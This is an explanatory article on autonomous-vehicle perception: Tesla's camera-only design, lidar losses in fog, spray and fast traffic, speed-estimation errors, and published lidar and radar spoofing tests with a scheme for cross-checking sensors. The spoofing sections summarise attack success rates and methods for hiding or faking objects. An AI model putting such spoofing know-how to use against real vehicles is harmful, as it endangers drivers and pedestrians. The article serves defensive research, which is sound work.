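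Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car among flares and flashing lights, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that nobody had confirmed his account from the car's logs or established that poor visibility contributed to the crash.

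### The dispute over radar

Musk justified removing radar by saying it made the combined system worse. "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), he wrote in a post reproduced in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He added that humans drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be enough.

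Matching a sensor's readings to the wrong object makes a fused estimate worse, while extra noise alone does not. The radars in Tesla's earlier cars were poor at telling a stopped car from an overpass. If the software places a bridge's radar echo in an empty lane, the car may brake for an obstacle that isn't there, known as phantom braking, unless the software uses the camera data to reject the echo. If the software always favors the camera data in such conflicts, the radar adds little.

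Whether a second sensor helps depends on how the software handles disagreement between the two. Suppose that in strong glare a camera misses 30 of every 100 hazards and a radar independently misses 20. If the vehicle brakes when either sensor detects a hazard, it misses 6 of the 100 but also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. If it brakes only when both detect the hazard, it misses 44, more than with the camera alone. Musk's claim can therefore be true of a system that requires agreement, as emergency braking did in the Culver City Tesla and the BlueCruise Fords.

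A better design would rely on the camera in clear air and on radar in fog or glare. It would have to detect when the camera is degraded, and NHTSA suspects that Tesla's function for doing this does not work. Radar can partly solve this problem, because a persistent echo from an object the camera cannot find is a sign that the camera may be degraded.

Radar would help most with a moving vehicle ahead, because the vehicle's speed distinguishes it from bridges and signs. Even an old radar would have a good chance of tracking a moving vehicle that the camera had lost. It would probably have helped little with a stopped car, or with a pedestrian standing among stopped cars, as Story was. NHTSA has not disclosed how many of the lost lead vehicles were moving, which strongly affects how many of the crashes radar might have prevented.

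According to Electrek, Musk wrote to its editor that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but defended the camera-only choice by saying that no such radar existed. The editor replied that some already existed. Electrek also reports that Tesla engineers had tried to talk Musk out of removing radar, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras. Imaging radar has weaknesses too, such as speed readings that can wrap around to a false value above a low limit, but sunlight does not cause them, so cameras and radar would seldom fail together.

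People had already crashed in the glare near Rimrock before the Tesla arrived, so the comparison with human drivers does not support camera-only driving here. A system that sees as well as a person would fail in the same glare, and a second kind of sensor is useful precisely where human sight fails.

Tesla has had good results in other conditions. In May 2026 the camera-only Model Y became the first car to pass NHTSA's new driver-assistance tests, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA says the Tesla Model Y is the first car to pass* (2026). This is evidence that cameras can work on a test track, but such tests usually take place in good visibility. Tesla also cites fleet statistics as evidence that FSD is safer than human driving. Senator Markey's office (2026), drawing on a Reuters investigation, calls the analysis behind them weak and misleading. Even a sound overall figure would not settle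 the question about radar, since a system could have fewer crashes than people on clear days and still be dangerous in the few hours a year when the sun is low and straight ahead.

Tesla may have the closest thing to a direct test of its cars with and without radar in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked the company for its reduced-visibility validation work from before and after the 2021 change, and for any comparisons between versions. Tesla could also in principle run both systems on the same roads, because its older cars carried radar that it later switched off by software. Jalopnik points out that a recall could hypothetically turn those radars back on, but that cars built since have none. A software remedy for the newer cars would have to work with their cameras, by recognising poor visibility sooner or by driving more slowly in it.

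## Lidar in spray, fog and fast traffic

Unlike a camera, a lidar works in the dark and does not have to infer distance from an object's size. But in bad weather or fast traffic, its light may not return, may return from a water droplet, or may reach one end of a vehicle noticeably later than the other. Most lidars work out speed from changes in position, so each of these faults can produce a false closing speed.

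### Lost returns

An echo weakens with the square of the distance and in proportion to how much light the surface reflects. Makers therefore quote a lidar's range for a surface of stated reflectivity, often 10 percent, though *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* warns that they measure it in different ways, which confuses buyers. A lidar that can just detect a 10 percent surface at 220 m would lose a black car that reflects 2 percent much sooner:

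range = 220 × √(2 / 10) = 98 m

Rain makes this worse because a film of water reflects some of the light away from the sensor, as a mirror would. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rotating lidar rated to 220 m, one of several sensors that the UK's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office aimed at fixed targets outdoors for two years. The lidar's echoes dimmed in a storm that peaked at 112 mm of rain an hour. They also dimmed in fog, and their brightness followed visibility closely when visibility was below about 750 m.

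The number of points on the targets rose in both cases, probably because wet surfaces scattered more light. The targets were highly reflective and less than 50 m away, so the result may not apply to a dark car at 100 m. Even so, software cannot treat a large number of points as proof of a clear view.

Fog weakens the light on the way out and again on the way back. *FogDrive (2026)*, a set of simulated driving data, uses the standard formula:

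share of the echo left = e^(−2αR)

Here R is the distance to the object and α is the density of the fog, about 3.0 divided by the visibility. When visibility is 165 m, the lidar receives 16 percent of the clear-air echo from an object 50 m away. This falls to 5 percent when visibility is 100 m and 0.25 percent when it is 50 m.

A lidar normally turns only clear peaks in the returning light into points, so it discards some weak echoes that reach the detector. *Fog-FWL (2026)*, which recorded the full signal instead, found that this method discards most returns from objects in dense fog. Its data cover only artificial fog and nearby vehicles, so it is not known how much of the lost range better processing could recover on a road.

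### A stopped car in heavy fog

In *Reading the Fog*, Lee (2026) tested how close a car has to get to a stationary car in heavy fog before its lidar detects it. A Hyundai Ioniq with two roof-mounted 32-beam lidars drove towards the stationary car on a closed track, starting more than 50 m away. A standard neural-network detector searched every scan for the stationary car, and satellite positioning gave the true distance at the first detection. Over 14 recordings in six fog scenarios, that distance ranged from 27 to 47 m.

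A car that takes half a second to confirm the object and apply the brakes, then brakes at 7 m/s², can stop within 27 m from about 59 km/h and within 47 m from about 80 km/h. In slides on the UN rule for Level 3 motorway driving, Ritter (2025) lists a minimum forward detection range of 46 m at speeds up to 60 km/h and 150 m at 130 km/h. In the worst of Lee's runs, the lidar would have fallen short of this requirement at any speed.

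The detector also sometimes missed the car and sometimes reported an object where there was only a cluster of fog points. Its confidence scores were at their usual levels in both cases, so they gave no warning of the failures. As with Tesla's cameras in glare, the planner needs a separate estimate of how far the sensor can see.

Lee estimates fog density from the light that fog within 3 m of the lidar sends back, using the rate at which that light fades with distance. Density alone predicted the distance at which the lidar first detects an object hardly better than guessing the average every time. A formula that combined density with three related measurements had an average error of 2.0 m, 58 percent less than guessing the average, and its predictions are useful for setting a speed limit.

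The visibility of 17 to 19 m that Lee gives for two further recordings should be about 14 m. The paper converts density to visibility with the constant 3.912, which it describes as the value for 5 percent contrast, but that is the value for 2 percent. The value for 5 percent is 3.0. The error does not affect the 2.0 m result, because the fitted formula absorbs any constant factor.

### False points and blocked windows

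Droplets can also return echoes. In the simulation behind *FogDrive*, the lidar records a point in the fog instead of the object whenever the fog's echo is stronger than the object's weakened echo. These false points gather a few metres from the sensor and move with it. A tracker that mistakes them for an object will place that object just ahead, with a closing speed of zero.

Spray thrown up by tyres forms a cloud of lidar points behind a moving vehicle, and at 100 km/h the cloud can be about 22 m long. Suppose a car 40 m ahead drives onto a wet stretch of road and this cloud builds up over one second. If the software takes the nearest point as the back of the car, the gap appears to shrink from 40 m to 18 m. The car seems to be closing at 22 m/s even though its distance hasn't changed, which causes phantom braking.

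Spray also hides part of a real car from lidar. In a test described in *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection (2024)*, water mist sprayed in front of a car hid 57 to 61 percent of the 757 points the lidar had recorded on the car's front.

Reflective signs cause blooming, in which the lidar reports a halo of points around the sign where there is only air. The signs send light straight back to its source, so their echoes can be hundreds of times stronger than those from painted metal. Stray light inside the sensor triggers neighbouring detectors, which produces the false points. If the halo extends half a degree, a sign 50 m away appears 0.4 m wider on each side, which may be enough to make it seem to extend into the lane.

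A dirty or worn lidar window weakens every echo. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a study NHTSA commissioned, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) put a heavily sandblasted acrylic panel in front of a 128-beam lidar. The number of points on a car 13 m ahead fell from 2,050 to 62. The number also falls with the square of distance, so at 52 m there would be only about four.

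The researchers used the car's satellite position to identify which lidar points belonged to it. Driving software on the road doesn't have that information, so the practical effect would probably be worse than the point counts suggest. In the UK tests, sensors also took time to recover after heavy rain stopped, probably because their windows and the targets were still wet.

### Smearing within a scan

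The faster an object moves, the more a lidar scan distorts it. *TUM autonomous motorsport (2022)*, which describes racing software from Munich, gives the example of a car at 60 m/s that moves 3 m during one scan at 20 scans a second. The team left this distortion uncorrected during races because the other cars were travelling at about the same speed, so their relative motion was small. The same reasoning does not apply to oncoming or stopped vehicles, whose relative motion is much larger.

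The smear on a single vehicle depends on how long the beam takes to cross it. The rear of a car 30 m ahead covers 3.4 degrees, which a lidar turning ten times a second sweeps in a thousandth of a second. At a closing speed of 30 m/s, the smear is only 3 cm. An oncoming car passing 5 m to the side covers 48 degrees. At a relative speed of 60 m/s, it moves 0.8 m while the beam crosses it, so it appears too long or too short by that amount.

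Lidar distortion grows with an object's relative speed, which helps explain why two findings seem to conflict. *MR-LiDAR (2026)* used a roadside lidar to record a car at 10, 30 and 50 km/h and found no detectable stretching as speed rose, but the expected smear at 50 km/h and a distance of 10 m is only about 10 cm. *HiMo (2025)* found larger distortions on faster objects and collected motorway data from heavy vehicles with several lidars to study them. Using several lidars makes the distortion worse because two of them may scan the same truck 50 ms apart. At a relative speed of 60 m/s, the merged point cloud then contains two copies of the truck 3 m apart.

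Software can correct lidar measurements of stationary objects for the vehicle's own movement, which is known accurately. To correct measurements of another vehicle, it needs that vehicle's speed, which is the quantity being estimated.

Errors in calibration, the record of each lidar's position and direction, have similar effects. Suppose two lidars measure the same car's position 0.3 m apart. When the car passes from one lidar's view to the other's, its measured position jumps by 0.3 m in a tenth of a second, which produces a speed error of 3 m/s. Tilt errors matter more for detecting obstacles. If the lidar points half a degree lower than the software assumes, the road surface 100 m ahead appears to rise 0.9 m and can look like an object in the lane.

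### The 2023 corruption benchmark

Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions*, compared many of these faults by running 24 object detectors on altered versions of three public driving datasets. They simulated 27 kinds of corruption in lidar and camera data, including snow, fog, motion, missing points and misalignment between sensors, and tested each at five levels of severity.

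Motion-related corruptions reduced performance the most, with a significant drop for every model. These included errors in correcting for the vehicle's own movement and smeared points on moving objects. Detectors that combined lidar with cameras were more robust, while camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to damaged images.

The benchmark shows which faults hurt detectors most at the severities that Dong and colleagues chose, but these simulated severities may not match road conditions. Later work has tried to address this. *MultiCorrupt (2024)* focused on detectors that combine lidar and cameras. Lee describes MSC-Bench, which applies 16 combinations of corruption to camera and lidar data and also tests map-building software. *FogDrive* defines its fog levels by visibility in metres and leaves its radar data clean because simulated radar fog would add an effect that real fog does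 not have. The motorway recordings in *HiMo* contain real rather than simulated smearing.

These benchmarks mainly score whether a detector finds an object in roughly the right place, which tests speed estimates very little. In AevaScenes, Narasimhan and colleagues count a vehicle as found if its estimated centre is within 2 m of the true one. A detector could score perfectly this way while its position estimate jumped back and forth by a metre.

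### When the apparent centre jumps

At ten scans a second, a 1 m jump in an object's measured position from one scan to the next produces a false speed of 10 m/s. This can happen even when the sensor is working properly. Liu (2024) points out in *Instantaneous Perception of Moving Objects in 3D* that the pattern of lidar points on an object changes with its position relative to the sensor, so software cannot simply follow the same point from scan to scan.

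When a truck is stationary in the lane on a bend, the lidar may at first detect only its rear. The software assumes a length of 8 m and places the truck's centre 4 m beyond the rear. As the road straightens out of the bend, the side comes into view and the lidar measures the truck's full length of 10 m. The software then moves the centre to 5 m beyond the rear. If it divides this 1 m shift by a tenth of a second, it calculates that the stationary truck is driving away at 10 m/s.

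For a vehicle approaching at 30 m/s with 60 m to go, this changes the braking decision:

| | True values | With the false 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | 30 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Time to collision | 2 s | 3 s |
| Necessary deceleration | 7.5 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² |

If the side of the truck disappears from view instead, the centre jumps towards the vehicle. The software then calculates a closing speed of 40 m/s and may brake too hard.

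Tracking the nearest face of an object instead of its centre avoids much of this error, because the rear of the truck never moved. Narasimhan and colleagues' tracker adjusts the centre to allow for seeing only one face and changes its size estimate gradually. Neither method helps when the nearest visible surface changes, for example when spray hides the bumper and the nearest remaining points are on the rear window.

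### What smoothing costs

Software can also reduce false speeds by using more scans. One simple method fits a straight line through an object's recent positions and takes the slope as its speed. A single jump in measured position then has less influence, but the slope gives the speed at the middle of the period, not at its end. The table shows the effect of a 1 m jump and of a car ahead braking steadily at 6 m/s².

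| Period covered | Largest false speed from the jump | Delay | Closing speed missed when the car ahead brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s (2 scans) | 10 m/s | 0.05 s | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.5 s (6 scans) | 2.6 m/s | 0.25 s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.0 s (11 scans) | 1.4 m/s | 0.5 s | 3.0 m/s |

With the longest period, the jump is almost harmless, but the planner works with a closing speed that is half a second old. The Kalman filter from the earlier example has a similar trade-off. It limits the false speed from the jump to 1.5 m/s, but one second after the car ahead starts braking, it estimates a closing speed of 3.4 m/s when the true value is 6 m/s.

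Stowe and colleagues recorded what looks like a delay in the distance readings of a production camera that tracks vehicles internally. The camera's distance errors were largest when their test car stopped closing on another car and began to fall back. The camera overshot at that point and took some time to match the true distance again. The researchers attribute this to internal processing such as a filter, though they could not inspect it.

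The same problem affects the correction of smeared scans. *Correcting Motion Distortion for LIDAR HD-Map Localization (2023)* notes that filtering the vehicle's speed measurements suppresses noise but adds lag, which makes it hard to match a correction to the right moment when the vehicle changes speed quickly. This can happen during hard braking, when the planner needs accurate data.

Smoothing works better if the tracker first checks whether a change in speed is plausible. A car cannot gain 10 m/s in a tenth of a second, so the tracker can reject a jump of that size or treat it as a change in the car's apparent shape. But, as with wrapped radar speeds, the tracker may reject correct readings if the track started with the wrong speed.

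### Frequency-modulated lidar

A lidar that measures speed directly avoids this trade-off for motion along the line of sight. A common design of frequency-modulated (FMCW) lidar pairs a rising chirp with a falling one, as the spinning radar in the Toronto tests did. If an object is approaching, the Doppler shift lowers the beat frequency in the rising half and raises it in the falling half.

Suppose the frequency changes by 100 MHz every microsecond and a stopped car is 120 m ahead. Distance alone would give a beat of 80 MHz in both halves of the sweep. At a closing speed of 30 m/s and a wavelength of 1,550 nm, the Doppler shift is 39 MHz, so the lidar measures 41 MHz in the first half and 119 MHz in the second. Half the sum, 80 MHz, gives the distance, and half the difference, 39 MHz, gives the closing speed. The calculation does not use the car's apparent centre.

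Narasimhan and colleagues trained four detectors on the same data with and without the Doppler readings to measure how much the readings help. The table gives the average speed error in m/s for moving vehicles out to 400 m.

| Detector | One scan | One scan with Doppler | Five scans | Five scans with Doppler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 9.9 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| DSVT | 10.0 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
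| VoxelNeXt | 5.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| TransFusion | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

With only one scan, a detector without Doppler has to infer speed from an object's shape and surroundings. Adding Doppler cut the speed error by 40 to 68 percent. With five scans, Doppler made little difference, and two detectors did slightly worse with it. Its main benefit is therefore a faster response, since TransFusion with one scan and Doppler was about as accurate as with five scans, which take 0.4 s longer to collect.

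The averages cover only vehicles that a detector found. Doppler had mixed effects on pedestrian detection. With one scan, it raised TransFusion's average precision for moving pedestrians beyond 200 m from 0 to 42, but CenterPoint's stayed at 0. Within 100 m and with five scans, adding Doppler lowered both detectors' scores, one from 35 to 21 and the other from 36 to 25.

A simpler tracker, with Doppler and no neural network, had an average speed error of only 1.0 m/s. But it first discards every point that moves at less than 0.7 m/s over the ground, so it cannot find a stopped car. Radars that discard stationary echoes have the same weakness. The lidar still records a dense set of points on the stopped car, however, and the neural networks can use them.

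The same threshold removes a car crossing the view at 10 m/s whenever its direction is within 4 degrees of perpendicular to the line of sight, because its radial speed is then below 0.7 m/s. At close range, software can recover the crossing speed because the front and rear of the car lie at different angles and give different radial speeds. The tracker requires those angles to span at least 12 degrees for objects within 30 m, and a 4.5 m car seen side-on reaches that only at about 21 m or less. Farther away, the tracker has to estimate the car's direction from its earlier positions, which brings back the smoothing delay.

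In bad weather, the case for FMCW lidar is weaker than its makers suggest. Narasimhan and colleagues show images in which the lidar works in fog and direct sun, beside other lidars, and without blooming around signs, but they give no range measurements in fog. Mixing the echo with a copy of the outgoing light rejects sunlight and other lidars' pulses, but it cannot recover light that fog has scattered away, so the echo still weakens with distance. Doppler readings can help to separate slowly drifting fog droplets from a moving car, but not from a stopped one.

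FMCW lidar also costs more. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, it needs lasers that hold a very stable frequency, and optical circuits that are still more expensive than the parts in pulsed units. Aeva is supplying lidars for Daimler's automated trucks, according to the survey, and one of its production models has a reported range of 250 m for dark objects.

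## Spoofing tests on lidar and radar

Spoofing deliberately adds false points to a lidar scan, as fog and spray do by accident. In published tests, researchers have made false objects appear, made real ones vanish and changed the speed a radar measures.

### The first attacks on driving software

Early experiments added false points to a lidar scan but left open whether driving software would treat those points as an obstacle. Cao, Zhou and colleagues tested this on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019). They repeated an earlier attack with several patterns, including a false wall, and Apollo detected none of them as an obstacle. The attack covered only about 8 degrees of the lidar's view, which is probably too narrow to look like a vehicle close ahead.

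The researchers then assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of Apollo's neural network, and calculated where to place the false points. With 60 points, about 75 percent of attempts produced an obstacle 2 to 8 m ahead. A real vehicle can return as many as a thousand points, but Apollo made up some of the difference by grouping false points with echoes from the road. In one case, this grouping turned 20 false points into an obstacle of 283 points.

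When Cao and colleagues fed scans containing a false obstacle to Apollo in a simulator, it planned a stop from 43 km/h within one second. That requires braking at about 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver, but the simulator had no physics and moved the vehicle exactly as planned. The result is good evidence that a false obstacle can reach the planner, but it is weak evidence about what would happen to a real car, because the team had not shown that anyone could aim at a moving one.

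### Lidar tests at up to 60 km/h

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested lidar spoofing against a moving car in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. By their count, no earlier test had involved a target faster than 5 km/h or farther away than 15 m. On a private road, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards a pedestrian standing 2 m beside the lane. The researchers attacked the lidar from the roadside, starting when the car was about 110 m away, and repeated the test at six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h.

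The tests used two recent lidars. One had pulse fingerprinting, which marks the lidar's own pulses so that it can reject light from other sources. The table shows the share of scans in which the detection software missed the pedestrian. The attacked runs were at 60 km/h.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Lidar 1, attacked | Lidar 1, no attack | Fingerprinted lidar, attacked | Fingerprinted lidar, no attack |
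|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

On lidar 1 the attack worked almost perfectly until the car was 20 m away, and driving faster did not weaken it. Sato and colleagues give 20 m as the braking distance from 60 km/h, but a vehicle also needs time to react. If a car travelling at 60 km/h first detected the pedestrian at 20 m and took half a second to start braking, it would still be moving at about 39 km/h when it reached him.

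On the fingerprinted lidar, spoofing had a clear effect only beyond 30 m. Between 20 and 30 m the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack, so its misses at that range are weak evidence of spoofing's effect. The two lidars also used different detection software, so their results are hard to compare.

The researchers then projected a false wall at an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern, again with the car travelling at 60 km/h. The wall had about 250 points when it was 50 to 60 m away and about 1,000 at 20 to 30 m. It stayed fixed on the road, so its closing speed was the car's speed, 16.7 m/s. To stop before the wall, the car would have to brake at 2.5 m/s² if its software detected the wall as an obstacle at 55 m, and at 6.9 m/s² if it did so only at 20 m.

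Those tests used no driving software, so the researchers ran others at much lower speeds with a small automated vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. With no attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. Under attack, at up to 5 km/h, it failed to detect the mock car and hit it. In a separate run at 15 km/h, it braked for a false wall and stayed stopped throughout the attack.

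These tests resemble traffic more closely than earlier ones did, but they still differ greatly from it. The road was straight, flat and empty, the researchers knew the height of the lidar, and the automated vehicle appears to have relied on lidar alone. Robotaxis also have cameras, radars and usually several lidars. Sato and colleagues think an attacker could handle several lidars with more equipment, but they did not test this, and they accept that companies such as Waymo may have their own protections. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, finds that hiding an object leads to a collision only if the attack is sustained, the target is close and lidar dominates the sensor fusion.

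### Newer detectors on recorded traffic

Newer detection software might be harder to fool. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on Waymo vehicles' recordings of 195 drives, each about 20 s long. They simulated attacks by adding the points of a vehicle recorded elsewhere or deleting most of the points around a real one, at rates that Sato and colleagues had measured.

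The detectors accepted 32 to 54 percent of the densest false vehicles when these stood still on the road and 10 to 39 percent when they kept a constant distance ahead. A false vehicle at a constant distance has a closing speed of zero and needs little braking, whereas the automated vehicle approaches a stationary one at its own driving speed. The detectors were therefore easier to fool with false vehicles that cause harder braking.

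Detectors that combine several scans missed fewer hidden vehicles but accepted more ghosts. In the test that deleted points over the widest angle, a single-scan detector missed 77 percent of the hidden vehicles and a 32-scan detector missed 50 percent. In the test with parked ghosts, the single-scan detector accepted 32 percent of them and the 32-scan detector accepted 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is a common training method, in which developers add examples by pasting vehicles from one scan into another, so the network learns to accept vehicles that appear suddenly.

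One of the nine detectors combines camera images with lidar data. It detected 37 percent of the fake parked vehicles as real and missed nearly every vehicle in one of the tests that hid real vehicles. Evidently, feeding data from two sensors into one neural network does not ensure that errors in one are corrected using the other.

The attacks worked well only when they lasted several scans. A detector using four scans missed about 47 percent of targets after one attacked scan and 90 percent after four, but only 15 percent once the next clean scan arrived. The figures for hiding vehicles are probably a little high because they include vehicles the detector would have missed anyway. Nobody has repeated the comparison with real spoofing equipment.

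### Radar

A radar attack can falsify closing speed directly, because radar measures speed as well as distance. In *Who is in Control?* (2020), the attackers stood beside the road and already knew the type of radar. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, falsified distance and speed together, so that a phantom vehicle moved like a real one. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports attacks that made real car radars working at 76 to 78 GHz detect moving objects that did not exist and miss real ones.

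Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023), in *MadRadar*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the radar's settings. Their system worked out the settings by listening, then added false objects, hid real ones, or did both at once so that a real object seemed to move. In simulations of a full-scale car radar, 90 percent of the false objects were within 1.1 m and 0.12 m/s of the intended distance and speed. The physical prototype, which ran at 1.5 GHz because 77 GHz equipment was too expensive, was much less accurate, with 90 percent of its false objects within 9.7 m and 1.8 m/s of the intended values.

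In the outdoor tests, a stationary radar was tracking a car that drove away at about 9 m/s. The radar lost the car as soon as the attack began, when the car was 50 m away. In another run, the radar lost the car and reported one approaching from 75 m at 10 m/s. The researchers then put the radar in a car moving at 4.5 m/s and the attacker in a car ahead moving at 13 m/s. The gap was growing at 8.5 m/s, but the radar reported an object closing at 12 m/s from 100 m away, an error of about 20 m/s.

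A planner that accepted this reading would calculate a time to collision of 8.3 s and a required deceleration of only 0.7 m/s². If the vehicle kept its speed, the required deceleration would rise to 1.8 m/s² when the phantom reached 40 m and 3.6 m/s² at 20 m. The researchers recorded the radar signals and processed them afterwards, without driving software, a camera or lidar, so no vehicle braked in these tests.

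The opposite error may be more dangerous. In eeNews Europe's *MadRadar makes cars hallucinate*, Miroslav Pajic, one of the researchers, describes adaptive cruise control that speeds up because it wrongly detects that the car ahead is speeding up. If both cars are travelling at the same speed 30 m apart and the rear one accelerates at 1.5 m/s² for 3 s, the gap shrinks to about 23 m and the closing speed rises to 4.5 m/s, while the radar still shows the car ahead keeping its distance.

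According to a survey, *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), one system has spoofed commercial car radars at over 100 m in moving tests. In simulation, Xiao, Zhou and Yan placed false objects at chosen distances and angles, with average errors of 0.45 m and 2.67 degrees (*Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving*). At 50 m, that angular error shifts the false object sideways by 2.3 m, enough to put it in the next lane, where it might not cause any braking.

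### Checking distance against Doppler

Radar gives the software two ways to determine closing speed. A crude spoofing attack may get only one of them right, so comparing the two can expose it.

1. Record the object's distance at two moments, say half a second apart.
2. Divide the change in distance by the time. This gives one estimate of closing speed.
3. Average the Doppler readings over the same half second. This gives another. Averaging matters because the car ahead may be braking.
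4. Compare the two, allowing for measurement error. If each distance is typically 0.2 m off, the speed in step 2 is typically 0.57 m/s off, and a tolerance of three times that is 1.7 m/s.
5. Look for the same object in the lidar and camera data, at the same place and with the same motion.

In step 5, if the distance falls from 80 to 75.1 m, the camera image must grow by 6.5 percent (80 / 75.1 ≈ 1.065).

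The table shows a real car and a false object whose sender set a speed but left the distance almost fixed.

| | Real car | False object |
|---|---|---|
| Radar distance at the start | 80.0 m | 80.0 m |
| Radar distance 0.5 s later | 75.1 m | 79.8 m |
| Closing speed from distance | 9.8 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| Closing speed from Doppler | 10.0 m/s | 10.0 m/s |
| Difference | 0.2 m/s | 9.6 m/s |
| Lidar | Car at 75 m | Nothing |
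| Camera | Car grows from 45 to 48 pixels | Empty lane |

The false object fails at step 4, before the software checks the other sensors. The planner has time to wait for the result, because avoiding an object 80 m away that is closing at 10 m/s requires braking of only 0.6 m/s². At 20 m and 16.7 m/s, as with the false wall, waiting half a second would use up 8 of the 20 m.

Another test uses the closing speed of a stationary object, which is determined by the vehicle's own speed and the object's angle. *RaUF* (2026) reports that real stationary reflections match this expected speed and most spurious ones do not. Moving cars do not match it either, so the software can't reject an echo on this test alone.

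### What gets past the check

Komissarov and Wool's phantom would pass steps 1 to 4, since its distance and Doppler speed change together. So would MadRadar's false objects, which Hunt and colleagues moved from frame to frame at the imitated speed. Only the lidar and camera can expose these false objects, and in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) designed an attack on the data from both, so that both show the same false object. The attack assumes that the attacker can coordinate false data in two different kinds of sensor, which is much harder than spoofing one.

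When spoofing hides an object, there are no readings of it to compare, so the software has to detect that data are missing. For example, a patch of road that should return lidar points may return none, or return points at random distances.

Bad weather makes comparing sensors a much weaker check against spoofing. In dense fog, a lidar may not detect a stopped car until it is less than 50 m away, as in Lee's tests, and a camera may see no farther. A real stopped car 80 m ahead would then appear only on the radar, and its distance and Doppler speed would agree, as they would for a carefully spoofed target. Software that ignored any object detected by only one sensor would ignore the real car.

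Ordinary faults can also pass a check that compares the change in measured distance with Doppler speed. A misaligned radar can place a car in the wrong lane, and a steel barrier can produce a ghost target, while the two measurements still agree.

A sensor that an attacker has taken over is worse than a spoofed one, because the attacker can alter all the data it sends out. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) studies malware inside the lidar itself. According to the paper, attacks from outside are hard to keep up against a moving vehicle because they need precise aim and constant contact with the sensor, while malware needs neither. Checking a compromised sensor against its own data is useless, so it has to be checked against a different sensor, preferably one that does not share its software or network.

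Spoofing can also distort the vehicle's estimate of its own motion. *SoK* describes lidar attacks that do this until the vehicle drifts, and *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) checks the lidar against inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's acceleration and turning directly. The error also matters for closing speed. If the software thinks its own vehicle is 2 m/s faster than it is, every parked car ahead seems to be moving away at 2 m/s over the ground.

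### What false alarms cost

Genuine readings sometimes fail the check. The strongest radar echo from a truck may move from the rear bumper to an axle 2 m farther forward. Over half a second, that shift changes the speed calculated from distance by 4 m/s. A late reading can cause a similar mismatch between sensors. A wrapped Doppler reading also fails, so the software should unwrap it before flagging a possible attack.

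Random errors alone would cause many false alarms. A vehicle that follows 20 objects and checks each one ten times a second makes 720,000 comparisons an hour. If the errors follow a bell curve, 0.27 percent of unspoofed readings fall outside a tolerance of three standard deviations, which gives about 1,900 false alarms an hour. Doubling the tolerance to 3.4 m/s cuts this to about one every 700 hours, though real errors have more outliers than a bell curve.

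The wider tolerance lets through a false closing speed 3 m/s too low. If a vehicle is 50 m behind a car and closing at 15 m/s, its planner would calculate a required deceleration of 1.44 m/s² instead of 2.25 m/s². Comparing readings over a full second would halve the tolerance, but at a closing speed of 30 m/s the gap would shrink by another 15 m during the extra half second.

Since spoofing is rare, nearly all alarms would be false, so the vehicle's response to an alarm matters more than how many attacks it detects. If it ignores the radar, it may lose track of a real car. If it brakes for the worse of the two estimates, it will brake for objects that aren't there, and an attacker who cannot fool the check can still stop the vehicle by triggering it. At long range, the best compromise seems to be easing off the accelerator and widening the gap while other sensors measure again, but at short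 range there may be no good compromise.

In Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Cyber attacks can fool lidar on autonomous vehicles*, Spencer Hallyburton of Duke University favours stereo cameras as a check on lidar because they measure distance independently. He adds that no software has been validated enough to decide whether the two agree, or what to do if they do not.

### Protections built into the sensors

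Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random, so an attacker can't predict where a false point will land. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), an earlier paper from Sato's group, tested these lidars. According to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*, random timing and fingerprinting were effective against false objects, but attackers could still hide real objects from both old and new models. Hiding an object takes less precision because the false light only has to drown out the true echo.

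Fingerprinting protected lidars better against an older technique for hiding objects than against a newer one. In a stationary test by Sato and colleagues, the older technique removed at most about 20 percent of the points from two fingerprinted lidars. The newer technique removed at least 96 percent across an angle of 20 degrees, wide enough to cover a pedestrian or a car. Across 60 degrees it removed 90 percent on one lidar but only 38 percent on the other, so protection varies between models.

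Makers designed these features to keep lidars from interfering with each other, not for security. Sato and colleagues urge makers to strengthen them, but a more elaborate fingerprint needs more pulses, and doubling the pulses doubles the laser power, which can endanger people's eyes. If the total power stays fixed, the fingerprint uses part of it and the lidar's range shrinks.

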